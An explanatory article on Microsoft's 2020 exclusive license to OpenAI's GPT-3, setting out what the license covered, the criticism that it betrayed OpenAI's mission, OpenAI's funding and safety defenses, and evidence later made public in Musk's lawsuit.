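# The 2020 dispute over Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3

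## What Microsoft licensed, and what "exclusive" meant

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive license to GPT-3, then the largest language model in the world. Its owner, OpenAI, was a San Francisco laboratory founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Critics, including OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk, said the deal betrayed that mission. OpenAI answered that it needed the money and that developers could still use GPT-3 through its online service. The dispute continued into 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial.

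GPT-3 continues whatever text a user gives it. It can write the rest of an essay from the opening sentence, or a web page layout from a few lines of HTML. This ability depends on 175 billion parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that OpenAI gradually adjusted while running the model over nearly half a trillion words of text. That size was striking in 2020. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, and *Generation Text*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, put recent models from Google and Microsoft at 11 billion and 17 billion. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* gives estimates of $4.6 million to $12 million for the cost of training GPT-3.

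OpenAI sold nothing at first. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), a filing in a San Francisco court, quotes OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, which commits the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning to let anyone use the technology and build on it. The words "when applicable" left OpenAI some discretion. It used that discretion in 2019, when it held back the full GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released the full model that November after seeing, in its words, "no strong evidence of misuse".

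On 11 March 2019, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) explained in a court filing that investors in such a company can earn returns only up to certain multiples of what they put in. OpenAI wanted to use this structure to raise capital and to offer its staff the kind of equity that start-ups offer.

On 22 July 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI (Microsoft, 2019), part of which took the form of credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. OpenAI's post said Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". It also said OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as "preferred partner" for commercializing them (reproduced in Willison, 2026). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's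 Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) So in 2019 "exclusive" applied to Microsoft's supply of computing power, not to the licensing of OpenAI's technology.

In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API that let outside developers send text to a model that OpenAI ran and get text back, without receiving the model itself. GPT-3 was the most powerful model on offer. Developers had to apply and wait for admission, and by September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

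### Two announcements of one deal

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, announced the license on Microsoft's blog under the headline "Microsoft teams up with OpenAI to exclusively license GPT-3 language model". He repeated "exclusively license" in the text and said Microsoft would use GPT-3's "technical innovations" to build AI products for its customers. Much of the rest of the post is about openness. Scott wrote about democratizing AI, said he wanted Microsoft's AI platform to be available to everyone, including hobbyists, and noted that OpenAI would keep offering GPT-3 through its own API, which ran on Azure.

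OpenAI (2020) announced the same deal under the headline "OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft" and did not use "exclusive" or "exclusively" anywhere in the post. It wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", in addition to offering GPT-3 and future models through the API. It said the deal had "no impact" on API access, and that present and future users would continue building applications as usual.

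The two texts are consistent. An exclusive license is a permission that the owner agrees to give to no one else. OpenAI described the permission, while Microsoft also mentioned the exclusivity. The difference is understandable, since Microsoft's customers would like to hear that competitors cannot get the same thing, and a developer who has just built an application on OpenAI's API would like to hear that nothing has changed. But someone who read only OpenAI's post could not have guessed that the deal excluded anyone, which was the part people went on to argue about.

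### What only Microsoft received

Every developer on the API could still use GPT-3, and VentureBeat wrote the same day that the implications of the license "weren't immediately clear". *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI's groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model*, Statt's report for The Verge, paraphrased a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the license gave Microsoft unique access to GPT-3's underlying code, which contained technical advances that Microsoft hoped to build into its products. *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) likewise reported that chosen users could send text to GPT-3 and receive its output, but only Microsoft would have the code, and so could "embed, repurpose, and modify the model as it pleases". GeekWire gave the same account that week.

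This reading is very likely right, though there is less evidence for it than its repetition suggests. The Verge's source was a spokesperson, while MIT Technology Review named no source for the point. The phrase "as it pleases" is the magazine's own wording, not a quotation from the contract.

"Underlying code" is also a loose expression. A language model's code is a fairly short set of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and it cannot produce a sensible sentence without the model's weights. GPT-3's weights, which took millions of dollars of training to produce, would fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A license to the code alone would have been worth little to Microsoft, so the reporters must have meant both the code and the weights.

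Under the 2019 arrangement, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer in Azure and ran the API on Azure too, so the weights were already on Microsoft's machines before the companies signed the license. The September 2020 license changed what Microsoft was allowed to do with them.

After Microsoft licensed GPT-3, a start-up admitted to OpenAI's API could still build the model into a product and charge for it. A tool for answering customer emails, for example, could send GPT-3 a prompt containing a few sample emails with good replies, followed by the email that needed answering, and receive a draft. The start-up could also use the filters and other tools that OpenAI supplied for adapting GPT-3's behavior to a particular job. This would have been all that many small companies wanted, and Tech Brew's *Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI’s GPT-3 Model* (2020) reported the continued access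 as good news for start-ups.

But the start-up never gets a copy of GPT-3. If a hospital likes the tool but insists that no patient's email leave its building, the start-up cannot install the model on the hospital's servers. It also cannot inspect the weights to find out why the drafts keep getting one kind of question wrong, or make a smaller, faster version of the model. If OpenAI raises the price or withdraws access, the product stops working. OpenAI had warned that it would cancel access for malicious users, a sensible precaution that also shows it controlled who could use the model.

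Microsoft had the model itself, so it could do the things that the start-up could not. According to MIT Technology Review, it could build GPT-3 into its own software, adapt it for a purpose OpenAI had never considered, and change its weights by training it further on Microsoft's own data. It could run the result on its own machines, without sending each request through OpenAI's API.

Statt overstated the license's reach, however, in writing that only Microsoft would benefit from all the advances that had gone into GPT-3. OpenAI had published a detailed paper on how the model worked and what text it had learned from, and even Musk, a critic, acknowledged that this enabled other people to build similar models. Some did, and by 2021 the company AI21 Labs was offering a model with 178 billion parameters. Microsoft's exclusive right covered one trained model. Anyone who could pay for the computing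 could still use the method, though almost no start-up could afford to.

Microsoft first used GPT-3 in 2021, when it built the model into Power Apps, its platform for making business applications, to turn users' plain-language requests into computer code. Later that year it began selling selected Azure customers access to GPT-3 itself. Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* promised a service robust enough for machine learning experts to work with the models "as they wish". The Batch's *GPT-3 for All* was more exact, reporting that customers could use GPT-3 but not modify it, and only for well-defined applications that met Microsoft's principles for responsible AI.

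The Azure service is the best evidence of how much the license allowed. Through it, Microsoft sold access to GPT-3, a broader use than OpenAI's phrase "for their own products and services" might suggest, since the phrase could be read to cover only features such as a better grammar checker in Word. OpenAI was also selling access, so start-ups could now seek it from either company, but neither would give them the model itself.

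### The terms, public and otherwise

Neither company announced the license's price or duration, and InfoQ reported that the terms were undisclosed. Neither announced a new investment either. Microsoft's $1 billion investment dates from July 2019, fourteen months before the license, though some reports from 2026 are unclear about this. MIT Technology Review called that money OpenAI's "second billion-dollar investment", which is also easy to misread. The magazine was counting the billion that OpenAI had raised as a young nonprofit as the first, not an earlier payment from Microsoft.

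Musk's lawsuit has since made many of the two companies' documents public; GeekWire reviewed more than 200 for a single article. Of the documents now public, the closest to the license is the 36-page contract from 2019, which became a trial exhibit in 2026. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter. The contract is relevant because OpenAI presented the GPT-3 license as part of the partnership that began with it. But the parties signed the contract more than a year before the license, so it may not contain the terms they agreed to in 2020.

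Musk alleged in his 2024 complaint that OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft in September 2020. He treated that license as covering OpenAI's pre-AGI technology in general, so it would include even GPT-4, a 2023 model, unless GPT-4 counted as AGI. OpenAI disputed this in its April 2025 answer to a later version of the complaint, stating that it had licensed its pre-AGI intellectual property and technology to Microsoft in a January 2023 agreement. If that is right, the 2020 license was much narrower than Musk claimed, and the broad one came more than two years later. The 2020 announcements support OpenAI's account, since both companies named GPT-3 and no other model as licensed.

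OpenAI's answer does not establish more than this. In it, OpenAI also denied a paragraph in which Musk alleged that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had caused the nonprofit to license its technology exclusively to Microsoft from 22 September 2020. That denial does not show that OpenAI disputed the license's exclusivity, because the paragraph also made other allegations, including broken promises to Musk and a breach of the Charter, and OpenAI denied them all in one standard sentence. Neither side quoted a clause of the 2020 license in these passages.

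What people later called Microsoft's exclusivity was broader than the license Scott had announced, which covered a single model. MIT Technology Review predicted in 2020 that GPT-3 would be only the first model OpenAI licensed exclusively to Microsoft, and the relationship did widen along those lines. By the mid-2020s, Microsoft held an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed to drop that right in April 2026.

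The most important unknown is how far the license restricted OpenAI itself. OpenAI clearly kept the right to run GPT-3 and sell access to it. If "exclusive" had its ordinary meaning, OpenAI gave up the right to license the model itself to Microsoft's competitors, such as Google. It is less clear whether OpenAI also gave up the right to an open release, meaning publication of the weights for anyone to run, study and modify. It is hard to believe that Microsoft's lawyers would have allowed a release that let every competitor run GPT-3, but this is a guess based on commercial sense. Exclusivity can expire after a fixed time or cover only commercial use and not research, and neither company said in September 2020 whether this license had any such limit. In any case, OpenAI was already withholding the weights when it launched the API in June, three months before it announced the license.

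## The case that the license betrayed OpenAI's mission

Critics of the license complained, often together, that OpenAI had stopped being open, that it had given the benefit of its best work to one rich company, and that a laboratory which had promised to be free of financial pressure now depended on a corporation. The first complaint has received most of the attention since, because of OpenAI's name, but the three are distinct. For example, OpenAI could have kept GPT-3's weights secret and still licensed them to any company that met its terms. It would then have been closed without favoring anyone.

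### MIT Technology Review's argument

MIT Technology Review made the case most fully the day after the announcement, in *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model*. It wrote that a lab meant to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world", and presented the license as the end of a change that had begun in early 2019.

The argument started from what OpenAI had told its backers. The magazine said that OpenAI raised its first billion dollars on the premise that it would pursue AI for everyone's benefit, and that OpenAI claimed its independence from commercial incentives made it uniquely fit to look after the technology. The figure is wrong, because backers had committed a billion dollars in 2015 but the nonprofit raised only $130.5 million, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit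 representatives and former OpenAI employees. The premise, however, is accurate, and the argument depends on it.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in early 2019 and set up its for-profit arm shortly afterward. The magazine reported that many people suspected a commercial motive, since a lab can still license a model it has not given away. This suspicion is not very convincing for GPT-2, because OpenAI released the full model that November, after Microsoft had invested, and so gave up whatever it might have sold. The article omits that release. But the suspicion fits GPT-3 rather well, since OpenAI withheld that model in June 2020 and licensed it exclusively in September.

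The magazine also reported, without naming a source, that in the months after Microsoft's investment, Altman's internal messages began to stress the need to commercialize OpenAI's technology to keep paying for the research. This is easy to believe because OpenAI also publicly defended its commercial turn by saying it needed the money. The magazine concluded that the license "solidifies OpenAI's transformation" and expected more exclusive licenses to follow.

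These events cannot establish OpenAI's motive, because a lab would have taken the same steps whether it was quietly abandoning its mission or still believed in it and had found out how much large models cost.

The article's closing argument is stronger because it does not depend on motive. The most advanced AI required so much computing that only the wealthiest companies could pay for it, which gave them outsize influence over what researchers studied and over the algorithms that shape people's lives. Some experts wanted the government to fund academic labs instead, but the US government had struggled to organize that. OpenAI had looked like another alternative, a leading lab that would rely on neither corporate nor government money. If OpenAI also needed a tech giant, the world had lost that alternative, which was a larger loss than access to GPT-3's weights.

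The magazine idealized the early OpenAI somewhat. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) listed Amazon Web Services and Infosys among its donors and wrote that it expected to work with companies to deploy new technologies. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a September 2016 message in which Altman sent Musk proposed terms for Microsoft to supply $60 million of computing for $10 million. But by September 2020 Microsoft had a right to share in OpenAI's later profits and an exclusive license to GPT-3, neither of which a company normally gets in return for a gift or a discount.

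### Musk, Etzioni and other critics

On 24 September a Twitter user posted a headline about the license, wrote that he had thought OpenAI was supposed to democratize the technology, and tagged Musk. Another user joked that OpenAI might as well become "ClosedAI". According to CentrumXP's *Elon Musk OpenAI zostal pojmany przez Microsoft* (2020), a Polish news report, Musk was replying to this joke. In the reply, which CNN quoted, he wrote, "This does seem like the opposite of open," and added, "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

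News outlets picked up Musk's post because he was a co-founder, and it later became evidence in his lawsuit. But on 24 September he was reacting to a headline, not speaking from inside knowledge. He had stepped down as OpenAI's chairman in February 2018, and CentrumXP reported that he had said earlier in 2020 that he had no control over OpenAI's work and no insight into it. His phrase "opposite of open" was also too strong, because OpenAI had published the model's design and developers could apply to use it.

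One user in the thread objected that people were confusing OpenAI with open-source software. He argued that a software company can publish its code and still sell products that run on it, whereas OpenAI's model is the part that makes the product work. That is a decent reason for a lab that needs revenue to keep its weights private, but it doesn't justify licensing them to only one company.

Oren Etzioni made the same joke as the Twitter user when GeekWire asked him about the deal. He said OpenAI "should be renamed ClosedAI" because it was a for-profit company "for all intents and purposes". Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, so he knew from experience that such a lab could exist, though his had not trained anything the size of GPT-3. But he treated being closed and being for-profit as the same fault. A nonprofit can keep secrets, and a for-profit company can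 publish its work, as Google did with the basic design on which OpenAI built GPT-3.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, mocked the word "democratize" after Microsoft wrote that the license would help it expand Azure "in a way that democratizes AI technology". Microsoft's claim is defensible if democratizing a technology means letting more people use it, since outside developers were getting GPT-3 through the API. It is much harder to defend if the word means giving more people control, because OpenAI could cancel those developers' access. Musk had meant control when he helped launch OpenAI. He argued in 2015 that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have an AI superpower (quoted in the Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*).

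Even people who liked GPT-3 noticed that OpenAI would decide whether it stayed open. Greg Gottesman of Pioneer Square Labs, a Seattle company that creates start-ups, told GeekWire that his team was building several prototypes on GPT-3 and found the results "shockingly good" more often than not. He added that "our hope is that the platform will remain open".

Connor Leahy thought the companies had communicated the deal poorly, a milder criticism than might have been expected from a co-founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build an openly available equivalent of GPT-3. He was right about the communication, since OpenAI's announcement did not mention that the license was exclusive. Better wording would have spared OpenAI some anger, but Microsoft would still have been the only company with the model itself.

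### How much openness OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's public promises in 2015 were loosely worded. Its launch post said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The post did not promise to publish everything, and it did not mention trained models. OpenAI did publish a detailed paper on GPT-3, so it arguably kept to the letter of these promises. Still, hardly anyone who read the post in 2015 would have guessed that OpenAI would one day license its most important model exclusively to another company.

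The open-source clause in the certificate of incorporation was just as loose, because it did not define "when applicable". Other parts of the certificate are much firmer. The copy attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. So the founders did not make a binding promise about open source, though they knew how to write one.

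The open-source clause may not have been in force when OpenAI licensed GPT-3. The letter Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI amended its articles on 23 April 2020, five months before the license. It quotes the articles' purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the articles still ban private gain.

The critics' best document on openness is OpenAI's lesser-known 2016 application to the Internal Revenue Service for tax exemption. OpenAI later gave it to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In the application, OpenAI said it would share software it developed "with the world under open source software licenses" and intended to make its research freely available "on a nondiscriminatory basis". It also said it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies and did "not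 plan to play any role in developing commercial products". These statements are not qualified by "when applicable", and an exclusive license is discriminatory because it favors one company over all others.

But these were statements of intention, which can lawfully change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity must report changes to its plans on its annual tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so. The application is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI deceived anyone, though it strongly suggests that in 2016 OpenAI understood openness to mean much more than offering an API.

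In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. This was a fairly clear public warning, two years before the GPT-3 license, that OpenAI no longer promised to publish everything.

But when OpenAI warned that it would become secretive, it gave safety and security as the reasons and did not mention revenue. Safety can explain why it kept GPT-3's weights from the public, since a spammer or propagandist could have run them without supervision. It does not easily explain why Microsoft could have the weights while another company with equally careful engineers could not. One could answer that every extra copy increases the risk of a leak, but OpenAI did not make that argument when it announced the deal.

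### "Yup"

OpenAI's strongest evidence that it had never promised unlimited openness is an email exchange from 2 January 2016, three weeks after its launch. A correspondent had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous and linked to a blog post arguing this. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

Sutskever replied that if an AI's abilities at some point leapt ahead very suddenly, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that had published everything would have made it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes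 later.

OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued. The Decoder's *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk with a blast from the past* doubted that the word amounted to a clear endorsement, which is reasonable if one reads only that email. But *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains two more similar exchanges. In June 2015 Altman proposed a plan to Musk that included an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied "Agree on all". In March 2016 Brockman showed Musk a draft answer to a question from Wired. Brockman had written that OpenAI thought it best to give its research away in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied "Sounds good".

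These replies are hard to reconcile with what Musk said afterward. In February 2023 he posted that he had named the company "Open" because it was to be open source, as Fortune (2023) reported. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) his lawyers alleged that Altman had sold him on a nonprofit that would "decentralize its technology by making it open source". At the 2026 trial he testified that the name "means open source", according to Robertson (2026). He had heard the qualifications and agreed to them, though perhaps he later forgot them and remembered the enthusiasm of 2015.

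The email is also awkward for OpenAI, because Sutskever added in a parenthesis that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Outsiders saw the launch post about publishing and sharing but not that remark, and some of them presumably took jobs because of the post. Musk's reply, "Yup", therefore counts heavily against him but hardly at all against Etzioni or anyone else who knew only what OpenAI had said in public.

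### If openness always had limits

OpenAI had reserved the right to withhold dangerous work, which weakens the complaint that it abandoned openness, though it still made an exclusive commercial deal over a model it had withheld. The complaint that it favored one company is not weakened in the same way, because the founders never attached similar limits to sharing the benefits. The clearest example is Brockman's emailed draft answer to Wired, which offers the best excuse for keeping GPT-3's weights private but also conflicts most clearly with giving them to Microsoft alone. He wrote that whatever happened to the research, OpenAI would give away all of its benefits, and that it wanted these "to accrue to the world rather than any one institution".

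Musk consistently opposed concentrating control of AI, though he was not consistent about open source. In April 2016 he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why the founders had created OpenAI. OpenAI's Charter committed it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

It is less clear how much power the license concentrated. Developers were benefiting too, so MIT Technology Review's word "simply" was unfair to them. Google could afford to train a comparable model, and since the founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, one could even argue that strengthening a rival spread power a little. But that helps only the largest companies. A university or mid-sized company that wanted the weights and could not spend millions of dollars on training had no alternative. For one model in 2020 this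 was a modest harm, and OpenAI could easily argue that it did not concentrate power "unduly." The objection becomes much more serious if Microsoft also gets the next few models.

OpenAI's own documents best support the complaint about financial dependence. In its 2017 California registration, OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and added that it wanted "to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". In the mission statement in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020), which covers the year it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI dropped the sentence about open sharing but still claimed to be unconstrained by a need for financial return.

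The figures in the same return make that claim hard to believe. The nonprofit received about $2.7 million in contributions in 2020, down from $33.6 million the year before. The 2020 total would not have covered even the lowest estimate of GPT-3's training cost.

OpenAI had rules meant to limit pressure from investors. Under the 2019 structure, investors had to accept that the Charter came before their returns, and where their interests might conflict with the mission, only board members without a financial stake could vote. These rules are sensible protection against an investor who wants a payout, but they work less well against one that also owns the computers on which OpenAI trains and runs its models, because such a company is hard to refuse even without a vote on the board.

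## OpenAI's defense: money for research and access for everyone

OpenAI made most of its defense three months before Microsoft announced the license. When it launched its API on 11 June, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of open-sourcing them. Revenue from the API would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Many of the models were so expensive to run that an open release would mostly help large companies, while an API could also reach small ones. Because nobody could predict every harmful use of a language model, it also felt "inherently safer" to start with access that OpenAI could later widen or withdraw.

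The misuse argument already appears in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, a report on the June launch. OpenAI may have written its other reasons with the license in mind, since it updated its post on 18 September, four days before the Microsoft announcement.

If OpenAI had given GPT-3 away, Amazon or Google could have run it as a service and kept the revenue, and OpenAI would have had less money for the next model. Selling access let OpenAI offer a three-person start-up the same model as a large company, and still cut off spammers.

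Few start-ups could have run GPT-3 themselves because of its size. To run it at a useful speed, they would have had to hold all 350 gigabytes of its weights in the memory of graphics cards. The best data-center cards of 2020 had 40 gigabytes each, so GPT-3 needed at least nine, and somewhat more in practice because the cards also need room for the text they are processing. Nvidia's top server that year held eight such cards, slightly too few for GPT-3.

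The model's size was a reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have offered one and published the weights too. Universities with large computers would have downloaded the model, and everyone else would have paid someone to run it. OpenAI would then have had to compete with other companies selling the same service, so the size argument partly depends on the money argument. OpenAI also kept private the seven smaller versions it had trained alongside GPT-3, and the size argument doesn't apply to them. The smallest had 125 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-2.

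### Altman's texts to Musk

In October 2020, a week after Musk's post about Microsoft capturing OpenAI, Altman texted Musk to defend the license. The exchange became exhibit 105 at the 2026 trial and is quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman wrote that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory, "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get the money "with the least compromise". He said OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" but kept the autonomy to release its own work, and would continue to provide API access to the model "to everyone".

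The Verge printed a slightly different and shorter version in *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft* (2026), a post about Musk's testimony. It has "we still retain autonomy" instead of "we still get to retain autonomy", which means the same thing, but it omits the sentence about the copy. In that sentence Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirms that Microsoft received the model itself. In 2020 the press had relied mostly on a Microsoft spokesperson for this.

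Altman's remark about autonomy is less informative. He gave the API as his example of releasing OpenAI's work, so he did not tell Musk whether OpenAI could still have published GPT-3's weights.

Musk, who later testified that Altman had reassured him, replied that they should talk. He did not think it "a winning approach to be (or at least appear to be) hypocritical", and added, "At least change the name." He didn't dispute that OpenAI needed billions or suggest another source for the money. When he later sent Altman a critical post about the license, Altman answered that OpenAI had finally hired a full-time PR person and that he hoped it could "start getting pr right". This was a poor answer to Musk, who objected to the deal as well as its presentation.

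Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defended OpenAI. He told GeekWire that OpenAI was "still working to benefit humanity" and had become more commercial to compete with the corporate labs, which he did not begrudge. He also thought the deal was practical, since Microsoft was better set up than OpenAI to license the technology. Domingos was not enthusiastic about GPT-3, which he considered "just scaling up pre-existing technology". If he was right, the world lost less when one company got the model. It would also strengthen Altman's argument, because a lab that makes progress by scaling up needs a lot of money.

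### Whether OpenAI needed billions

The strongest evidence that OpenAI needed money comes from Musk. On 26 December 2018, ten months after he left the board, he emailed Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI (2024) published the email with some redactions during the lawsuit.

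OpenAI had no prospect of raising that much from gifts. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, slightly more than the figure in the letter Not For Private Gain. Even at two billion dollars a year, OpenAI would have had to raise fifteen times as much each year as it received over those five years. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had an "appetite" for donating, but a "very large appetite" for investing.

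Even at the highest estimate of $12 million, training GPT-3 itself cost less than a tenth of what donors had given OpenAI. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's money mainly for later models. It had expected this for years. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that hardware spending would have to rise exponentially, though he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI.

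Musk's email does not amount to approval of the Microsoft deal, however. He was predicting that OpenAI would fail, and "forget it" was one of the two options he gave. OpenAI needed billions to keep up with Google, but Altman had told Musk nine days earlier that it had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

OpenAI's argument that it needed the money depends on the claim that it had to keep up with Google. Its Charter lists "technical leadership" among its principles, on the theory that a lab has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. Someone who rejects that theory can reasonably reply that OpenAI should have stayed small, studied safety on a donor's budget and published what it found. Musk did not hold that view. He wanted a counterweight to Google, and by 2018 he had concluded that a nonprofit funded by gifts could not be one.

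Musk had also wanted OpenAI to depend on a large company, his own Tesla. In early 2018 he forwarded an email in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Karpathy added that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free". Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that Karpathy was right. A merger with Tesla, a public company with its own shareholders, would probably not have left OpenAI freer than the license to Microsoft did. Karpathy also warned in the email that if OpenAI became a for-profit company, investors might push it "in the wrong directions". Critics of the license had much the same worry in 2020.

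OpenAI's need for money doesn't explain why it licensed GPT-3 itself to only one company. One obvious reason is that a company will pay more for something its competitors can't have. A filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), suggests a more specific reason. The lawyers describe the 2019 agreement as giving Microsoft a license to a single OpenAI model. If that model was GPT-3, OpenAI was delivering in September 2020 what Microsoft had already paid for with its first billion dollars. This would fit OpenAI's statement that the license was part of the partnership announced in 2019, and would explain why neither company announced a new payment.

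According to the same filing, Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, which neither company announced. So Altman was right that Microsoft would supply billions. It is harder to judge whether Microsoft was the source with "the least compromise", because Altman did not say in his text to Musk what other offers OpenAI had.

### Who "everyone" was

When Altman told Musk that OpenAI would continue to give everyone access, most people who wanted access did not have it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the API had begun as a free two-month private beta. Applicants still had to wait for admission. Before an admitted developer could release an application to the public, OpenAI also reviewed who would use it, how someone might misuse it, and how freely users could generate text with it.

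In November 2021, The Next Web's column *From Elon’s mind to Bill Gate’s wallet* still described OpenAI as selling access "on an invitation-only basis". That month, fourteen months after the license, OpenAI dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries. On 30 November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3. Fortune reported that anyone could open an account and use it for free. By the end of 2022, far more people were using OpenAI's models than could have run GPT-3 on their own machines. Altman's promise thus came broadly true, though later than his text implied.

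Wide access through an API also fits OpenAI's certificate of incorporation as amended in April 2020. In that amendment, OpenAI replaced its commitment to seek to open-source technology with one to "seek to distribute it", and an API is a way to distribute technology. OpenAI made this change seven weeks before it launched the API.

Researchers gained less from the API than developers did, because developers needed only GPT-3's output, while researchers often wanted to know how the model produced it. Through the API, a researcher could ask GPT-3 to continue a thousand sentences about nurses and engineers and count how often it made the nurse a woman. But she could not find the weights behind that association, change them, and see whether the bias went away. She also could not be sure she was testing the same model a month later, since OpenAI said in its launch post that it was "constantly upgrading"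 its technology. In January 2024 OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on its API, so outside researchers could no longer repeat their published experiments on them.

OpenAI ran an academic access program, but by September 2020 it had admitted only "a very limited number" of researchers out of tens of thousands of applicants, with priority given to work on fairness and representation. The Allen Institute for AI was one of its partners, but the institute's head, Etzioni, called for OpenAI to be renamed ClosedAI. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) later acknowledged that publishing a model's weights has benefits, including allowing people to research its internals, modify it, and run it on their own devices.

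### Misuse and the fear of rivals

In the same comment, OpenAI gave its best example to support the misuse argument. It had worked with Microsoft to find and shut out hackers, backed by several governments, who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to assist their attacks. If OpenAI had published those models, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware without OpenAI knowing. The example is convincing but limited, because OpenAI did not say how much the models had helped the hackers, and both models were more capable than GPT-3.

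The argument about misuse is weaker for GPT-3, and it partly conflicts with the argument about size. If only large organizations could run the model, an ordinary spammer could not have run it. A government could have, or a criminal who rented enough graphics cards, but that is a smaller danger than the one OpenAI feared with GPT-2, which anyone could run on a good home computer.

OpenAI could also protect the public only until someone else published a similar model. In May 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered researchers the weights of a model called OPT, which had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. That July, 22 months after the license, a large international group of researchers published BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, for anyone to download. BLOOM was weaker than GPT-3 on many English tasks, but in February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version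 beat GPT-3 on most standard tests. That version's weights fill about 26 gigabytes and fit on one card, whereas GPT-3 needed nine of the same cards. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week.

A two-year delay is useful if people learn from it, and OpenAI says that it and others learned a good deal from the API about how people misuse such models. But by the end of the two years, Altman himself wanted to publish one. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) reproduced from the trial evidence, he wrote that he would like to build and release a model with "the approximate capability of GPT-3" that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do so soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had released a popular image generator that August. Altman thought releasing OpenAI's model would discourage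 others from publishing similarly powerful ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

The part about discouraging other releases has a charitable reading. If OpenAI believed that it tested its models more carefully than others did, it might have wanted people to use its open model instead of a more reckless lab's. The part about funding has no such reading, because a lab has no obvious reason to keep funding from newcomers unless it wants to stay ahead of them.

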